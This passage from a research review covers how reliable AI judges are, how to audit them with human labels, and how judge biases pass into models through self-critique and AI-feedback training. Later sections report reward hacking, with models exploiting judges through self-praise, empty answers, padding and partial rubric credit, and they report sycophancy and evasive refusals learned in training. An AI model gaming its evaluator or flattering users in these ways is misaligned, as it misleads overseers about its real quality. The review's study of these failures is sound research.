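3. If a sentence's place on this line doesn't fit its rating, a person rates it again. An example would be a sentence that the judge called easy but that lies far towards the hard end.

Ehara compared the flagged ratings with those of two experts. Of the 20 most suspicious ratings, 17 to 20 differed from the expert's, depending on the judge and the expert. That is better than chance, but the judges disagreed with the experts so often that 20 ratings picked at random would probably have included 10 to 13 disagreements.

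Over the whole set, the method ranked a disputed rating above an undisputed one only 54% to 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. Using the judge's own probabilities gave 54% to 57%, and was slightly better than the new method at predicting disagreement with one of the experts. The method can therefore supply a short list of bad ratings, but it can't sort the rest. It also requires embeddings to capture the scale being rated, and Ehara doubts they would capture the difficulty of a physics problem.

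### Clusters of search queries

AI judges may repeatedly disagree with people on some kinds of question. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, studied verdicts on whether a document is relevant to a search query. They embedded about 20,600 query-document pairs, clustered similar ones, and compared four AI judges from 2024 with human assessors in each cluster.

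For some queries, the judges' agreement with people was high in one cluster and low in another. These queries often asked for a definition, depended on a policy or had several meanings. For "nonconformity in earth science", people accepted passages about geology, but the judges took "nonconformity" to mean social opposition.

The researchers needed human labels to find these queries. They suggest that developers could use the same warning signs to screen new queries without labels, but they didn't test this. Some of the variation may be noise, because agreement in a small cluster can be high or low by chance.

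### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models from different providers can help identify hard cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 825 statements by maths tutors into 30 categories. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority label matched the experts'. Labels from models by the same provider varied much less, so disagreement between those models was less informative.

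The researchers then used this signal to choose which statements experts should review. Six models from six providers labeled 6,595 new statements, and two experts labeled 120 contested ones and explained their choices. This took each expert just under three hours. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the labeling instructions, which raised accuracy on 4,032 separate statements from 53.4% to 64.9%. With the instructions the experts had revised themselves over six months, accuracy was 57.8%.

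The targeting may not account for all of the improvement. The study didn't have experts explain 120 randomly chosen statements for comparison, and the experts had already spent six months learning the task.

Labeling contested items can also be a poor use of labels if people disagree about them too. Lail tried to separate a judge's uncertainty from lack of knowledge from its uncertainty due to real disagreement among people, using the 100 human labels for each pair of sentences. For the same number of new labels, choosing the items with the most estimated uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most uncertainty of both kinds combined. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

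### Opening LLM Judges

A judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, may contain information about which answer people prefer even when its verdict is wrong. To look for this information, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from the activations of 50 open-weight judges. The table shows how often three methods matched the human labels on five of their eight benchmarks.

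| | One verdict | Both answer orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

The adversarial part of LLMBar consists of pairs in which the better-looking answer is worse. Much of the probe's success there could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained other information about people's preferences, although this doesn't show that the judges used it.

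On Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench, the probe was hardly better than asking the judge twice with the answers swapped. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the better length alone predicted the human labels on a benchmark, the more the probe improved on the judge's verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. On two further sets, where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probe didn't help.

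The researchers also erased the part of the activations that carried the preference for length. This removed the bias but left the judges' agreement with people unchanged.

The study came closest to testing a new judge version by training a probe on some judges and applying it to another. The probe raised agreement by 8 points on LLMBar but lowered it slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for models such as Claude and GPT.

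### When every judge makes the same mistake

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error that all of them make, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes all wrong together. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens when judges check facts without sources. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small open models then accepted or rejected each claim.

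Among the altered numbers that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted the same 15.9% of false claims. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted about 5%. For altered names, all three accepted 3.1%, compared with 0.2% if their mistakes had been independent.

JuryProbe first measures these shared mistakes on claims known to be false. It flags a panel if the judges' mistakes have an average correlation above 0.15, all the judges accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would, and chance is an unlikely explanation. It then gives every claim that a flagged panel's majority accepts back to the same judges, along with a trusted source. The table shows the results for altered numbers, averaged over ten tests with 150 true and 150 false claims each.

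| | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Verdicts with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no sources | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check claims on which judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe: check accepted claims | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only the disagreements left all the unanimous mistakes in place. JuryProbe removed them, but it couldn't restore true claims that the majority had rejected.

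The zero is a best case because the source directly contradicted each altered number. On scientific claims, Zhou and Lin also tried a basic search program that often missed the right evidence. With three retrieved sentences per claim, acceptance of false claims fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

Once JuryProbe flags a panel, it checks every claim the panel accepts, which a developer could do without it. It helps only by identifying panels that don't need this check. It did so consistently only on an artificial set of self-contradictory claims, where it avoided source lookups for 28% of claims but let through 0.4 percentage points more false ones. Zhou and Lin found no panel that was reliably safe on natural claims.

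A panel's passing test result can also become outdated when the type of false claim changes. When altered numbers replaced the self-contradictory claims, the panel accepted 42.9% of the false claims without a retest. When only a tenth of the false claims had changed, a retest with 190 labeled claims flagged the panel in nine of ten trials for altered numbers, but in only three of ten for altered names.

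### Auditing a judge with 300 human labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers that a judge has passed or failed, and can afford 300 human labels. The figures below are invented.

1. **Label 200 random answers.** The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The sample should include answers about which the judge is confident, because *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that concentrating on doubtful ones can miss confident errors. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), estimates based on random audits stayed valid even when the judges were biased or failed together.

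2. **Correct the average.** People pass 70% of the sample. The judge passes 82% of the sample and 80% of all the answers. The corrected pass rate is 70 + (80 − 82) = 68%. If the judge and people disagree on 16% of the sample, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Without the judge, the developer would need about 280 human labels to be equally precise.

3. **Compare the judge's errors across models and topics.** If it is much more lenient towards one model's answers, each model needs its own correction. With only 200 labels, the developer will detect only large differences.

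4. **Look for unanimous mistakes.** Two more judges from other providers grade the same 200 answers. All three pass 120 of them, but people fail 12 of those. That suggests about 600 such mistakes among the 10,000 answers. If the answers make factual claims, the developer should check the ones that pass against sources.

5. **Spend 50 labels on contested answers.** The raters explain their verdicts, and the developer uses the explanations to improve the judge's instructions. These labels must stay out of the average in step 2, because the answers aren't a random sample.

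6. **Test the revised judge on 50 new random answers.** None of their prompts should have appeared in the earlier steps. If the judge agrees with people on 84% of them, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. This is enough to catch a fall from 80% to 52%, but not one from 84% to 80%. A new judge version or a new domain requires fresh labels.

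## What happens when models are corrected or trained by AI judges?

A slightly biased judge may move a few models up or down a benchmark ranking. In a correction or training loop, the same judge influences what a model writes next, and the bias can grow with each round. Developers use two such loops: self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, and AI-feedback training, in which a model learns from preferences or rewards supplied by an AI judge.

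### Constitutional AI

Both loops go back to a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution. One is to prefer the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give.

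The first stage is self-critique:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful behavior.
2. The model criticizes its own answer according to one of the principles, picked at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times.
4. The researchers train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

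The second stage is AI-feedback training:

1. The new model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge model reads both answers and one of the principles, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. The researchers train a reward model on these probabilities, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.
4. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.

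Many newer systems leave out the reward model and use a judge's rubric score directly as the reward.

Crowd workers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well.

With too much training, the chatbot became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

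### Why selection enlarges a bias

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's value to people and a bias. The two are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 for value and 0.5 for bias. The score then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, and its correlation with value is 0.89, which would make this an unusually good judge.

Now choose an answer that is two standard deviations above average on the judge's score, or 2.24 points. On average, value and bias contribute in proportion to their variances:

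gain in value = 2.24 × 1 / 1.25 = 1.79

gain in bias = 2.24 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.45

The selected answer is good, but a fifth of its apparent gain is bias. If a model learns to write such answers, its typical answer will have that bias, and the next round of selection will add more.

Random errors by the judge can make a single answer rank first, but a model can't learn to trigger them because they don't depend on anything in the answer. A consistent bias, such as one towards confident wording, favors the same feature on every prompt, so training can teach the model to produce that feature.

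If the bias has standard deviation s and its correlation with value is ρ, an answer z standard deviations up on the judge's score has these expected gains:

gain in value = z(1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

gain in bias = z(s² + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

| Correlation between value and bias | Gain in value | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.76 |

Length probably correlates positively with quality, since longer answers often contain more information. Selection then improves answers slightly more than it would without that correlation, but it also adds much more bias, which the improvement makes harder to notice.

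Stronger selection scales up both gains. At four standard deviations, with no correlation, value rises by 3.58 and bias by 0.89. In this model, value never falls as long as bias varies less than value does. But real judges can also have rare, severe weaknesses that don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a judge is perfect except that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that adds 6 points to its score and nothing to its value. The table shows the average result when this judge picks the highest-scoring of a number of answers.

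| Answers to choose from | Judge's score for the winner | Value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The feature is usually absent from a set of 100 answers, and the judge picks well. With 10,000, some answers almost certainly have it, and one of them wins even though better answers are available. The score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

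### Errors that models leave in their own answers

Self-critique can also fail because the model doesn't correct mistakes it is able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim appeared in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

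Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (share of errors corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The cause seems to be training data. Most collections of example answers contain almost no cases of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples that included such corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

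Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When he instead put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to correct the rest.

The test also didn't ask models to check their work, as a self-critique loop does. Asking may remove part of the blind spot, especially if the answer arrives in a new message. But the experiment with labeled story ingredients suggests that telling a model it wrote the answer could make it more lenient.

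### Essays that improved only according to the judge

A critic's rising scores don't prove that an answer is getting better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's scores with people's ratings on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people then rated each version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

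With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the critic's scores climbed well above people's ratings, which fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they thought depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse. GPT-4 also scored the essays too high, but people thought its later rewrites did improve them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

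The conversation between the critic and the writer seems to have inflated the critic's scores. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that was given each essay on its own gave scores close to people's, and the gap between the critic and people stopped being statistically significant when the critic and the writer were given different numbers of earlier rounds. Perhaps a critic that has asked for changes raises its score when the writer makes them, whether or not they help. Pan and colleagues suggest that the critic and the writer share blind spots because they are the same model, but that can't fully explain the inflated scores, because the copy that scored each essay on its own was the same model too.

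The sample is too small to show that the gap disappears completely in those conditions. Still, a developer can easily reduce the risk by having a fresh copy of the judge grade the final version without seeing the conversation.

### Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers

The simplest kind of AI-feedback training fine-tunes a model on the answers that a judge scores highly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested what happens if some of those answers contain features known to sway judges, such as padding. They had GPT-4o add one such feature to a good answer and kept the result only if GPT-4o, as the judge, still gave it at least 9 out of 10.

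They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either 50 of these biased answers or 50 clean ones. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a small open model built for grading, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 92 new questions.

| Training examples | GPT-4o's score | JudgeLM's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 general and 50 clean | 8.74 | 7.92 |
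| 1,000 general and 50 biased | 8.79 | 7.99 |

According to GPT-4o's scores, the model trained on biased answers improved only half as much as the model trained on clean ones. JudgeLM scored the two models about equally. When the researchers added 1,000 general examples, GPT-4o's scores no longer favored the model trained on clean answers either.

The results show that a high score doesn't guarantee a good training example, at least according to GPT-4o. They don't show which biases the model learned, because Gao and colleagues didn't count the features in its answers or have people rate those answers.

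### Training against a judge with a known bias

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a judge than fine-tuning does, because the model keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores. Nobody knows the true quality of most answers, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by deliberately adding biases.

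The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either health questions or instruction-following tasks, while Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric. To bias the scoring, they added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. The bonus was large, since an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.5 without it. Each training run used one bias, and the model exploited it in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

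The table shows when exploitation began and how often each feature accompanied success in the first 60 steps of training. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
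| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often accompany good answers seem to spread sooner, probably because training rewards those answers anyway. But the model also learned to exploit the judge with self-praise after several hundred steps, even though self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers.

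Training with the bonus for self-praise also hurt performance the most. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the ordinary judge and 23.7 after training with the bonus. On a health benchmark, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, in the same order.

Another AI judge can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise from instruction tasks scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored the same habits. An AI agent did better by comparing early answers with late ones. Without knowing the bias, it located the start of exploitation to within about 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed it in three of the six runs.

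### Which loopholes get found?

A model can only learn from answers it produces, so which of the judge's weaknesses it exploits depends partly on what those answers are. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict, before training, which weakness a model would exploit first.

Researchers studied judges that compare an answer to a math problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept certain responses that contain no solution. For each of 14 kinds of response without a solution, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the weakness's exposure, the number of rewards that kind of response should earn per step at first.

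Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% are empty responses of kind A and the judge accepts 30% of those, it accepts about 3.1 of them per step, which is the exposure of A. If 0.5% are of kind B and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure of B is about 1.2. The model should learn to exploit A first, even though the judge is far worse at rejecting B.

The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. The kind of response that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the kind that the model produced most often was exploited first in two.

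A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model could exploit it. In a pair of related judges, the more accurate one was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three. Blocking the weakness that the model had exploited before delayed exploitation only briefly. In two such runs, the model started exploiting another weakness 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs.

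Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method has the model write eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

That is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, an accepted empty response may be the only answer that earns a reward, so it changes the model more.

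Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers were empty, so the researchers first trained it to write empty responses. Control runs without this step showed no exploitation. The prediction was also right in six further runs where empty responses made up only 3% to 3.8% of the preparatory training data. The study used only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only math problems. It therefore shows that exposure can rank known weaknesses, but not how often ordinary training would find any of them.

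### Rubrics that reward saying more

Models can exploit a judge without any planted bias or preparatory training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checked each answer against a rubric and supplied the reward. As a test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

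The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three test judges rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges mistakenly gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for only implying the required point, or for covering the right topic.

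A stronger judge therefore reduces this problem, but it can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. With the rubric, the three test judges preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or omitting something.

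No people compared the two versions. The test judges agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't validate the judges' overall preferences. Several judges reward length less than people do, so people might have minded the longer answers less. The drop in factual accuracy is harder to attribute to a difference between judges and people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also measures reward hacking by the gap between a training judge and a stronger one, and warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

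### Several judges as the reward

A panel of judges might be safer if the problem is one judge's weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with rewards from one or two judges. The table shows some of the model's HealthBench scores after training.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
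|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' scores did worse than using the better judge alone. Results improved when the researchers ignored the answers on which the judges disagreed most. They gave each of these answers the average reward for its prompt, so that it had no effect on training.

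The gain over the best single judge is 0.025, which may be within normal variation between training runs. The researchers don't report repeated runs for the medical test. They did repeat the training for science questions with right answers, and the gain there was not statistically significant. They also chose the cutoff using prompts from the medical test. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, a slightly narrower definition of "disputed" lowered the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 0.330 to 0.273.

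Dropping disputed answers also leaves shared biases in place, and a preference for length may be one of them. The model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts averaged 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training with any one of four judges. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, adding a length penalty to the reward cut the trained model's average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The extra length was evidently not needed for a good score, though this test cut off very long answers, which may have lowered their scores.

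### When AI feedback matches human feedback

AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback for training models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. For helpful dialogue, they preferred the model trained on AI feedback in 52% of direct comparisons. Training on both kinds of feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone.

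*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on such tasks at much lower cost, but that a judge's biases can distort training. These conclusions are compatible. In the first selection example, value rose four times as much as bias, so people would probably prefer the trained model to the original.

A tie in overall preference can also hide biases that people share. Both models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* wrote longer answers than the baseline, and the paper warns that length may have influenced the raters.

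Training can exploit human raters too. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a chatbot on crowd workers' choices of the less harmful answer. The workers rewarded evasive replies because such replies are harmless. The chatbot learned to give them, and after one objectionable question it could keep avoiding questions for the rest of the conversation.

This history also makes Constitutional AI's advantage over human feedback less clear. In the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But they trained the human-feedback model on older labels from workers who had not received that instruction. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from AI feedback.

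### Which biases have passed into trained models?

Researchers need to measure a judge's bias in a model's answers before and after training to show that the bias has passed into the model. Few studies do this, and almost none also have people rate those answers, which is needed to show that the bias takes the model further from what people want.

| Bias | Evidence that it passes into trained models |
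|---|---|
| Preference for length | Shown with several real judges, but not compared with what people want |
| Accepting answers that only partly meet a criterion | Shown with real judges, according to other AI judges |
| Accepting empty responses | Shown with real judges, after researchers taught the model to write them |
| Preference for self-praise, certain phrases or formats | Shown when researchers added it to the reward |
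| Sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) | Shown in a reward model |
| Leniency towards refusals | Inferred |
| Self-preference | Inferred |
| Cultural leanings, and preferences for measurable plans or bold text | Inferred |

The evidence on sycophancy comes from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which trained a reward model on preferences from Gemma, a Google model guided by Claude's constitution. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers then trained a version that could not reward behaviors they had listed as undesirable. Penalizing sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

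Some judging errors probably don't carry over to models trained on the judge's scores. If a judge scores every answer too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt. A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is also hard for a model to learn, since the model can't control where its answer appears. If the order is random, the preference only adds noise.

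Self-preference may partly cancel out in the same way when all the answers to a prompt come from one model. It could still matter when a judge builds a training set by choosing between answers from different models.

A judge that is more lenient toward refusals than users are could plausibly train a model to refuse too often. Pasch warned of this, but his data cover only judging, not training. In Constitutional AI, however, the chatbot trained with AI feedback was less evasive than the one trained on human feedback. The paper's principles and its instructions to raters both favored answers that engage with the question, so the outcome may depend more on what developers ask judges to reward than on how lenient the judges are.
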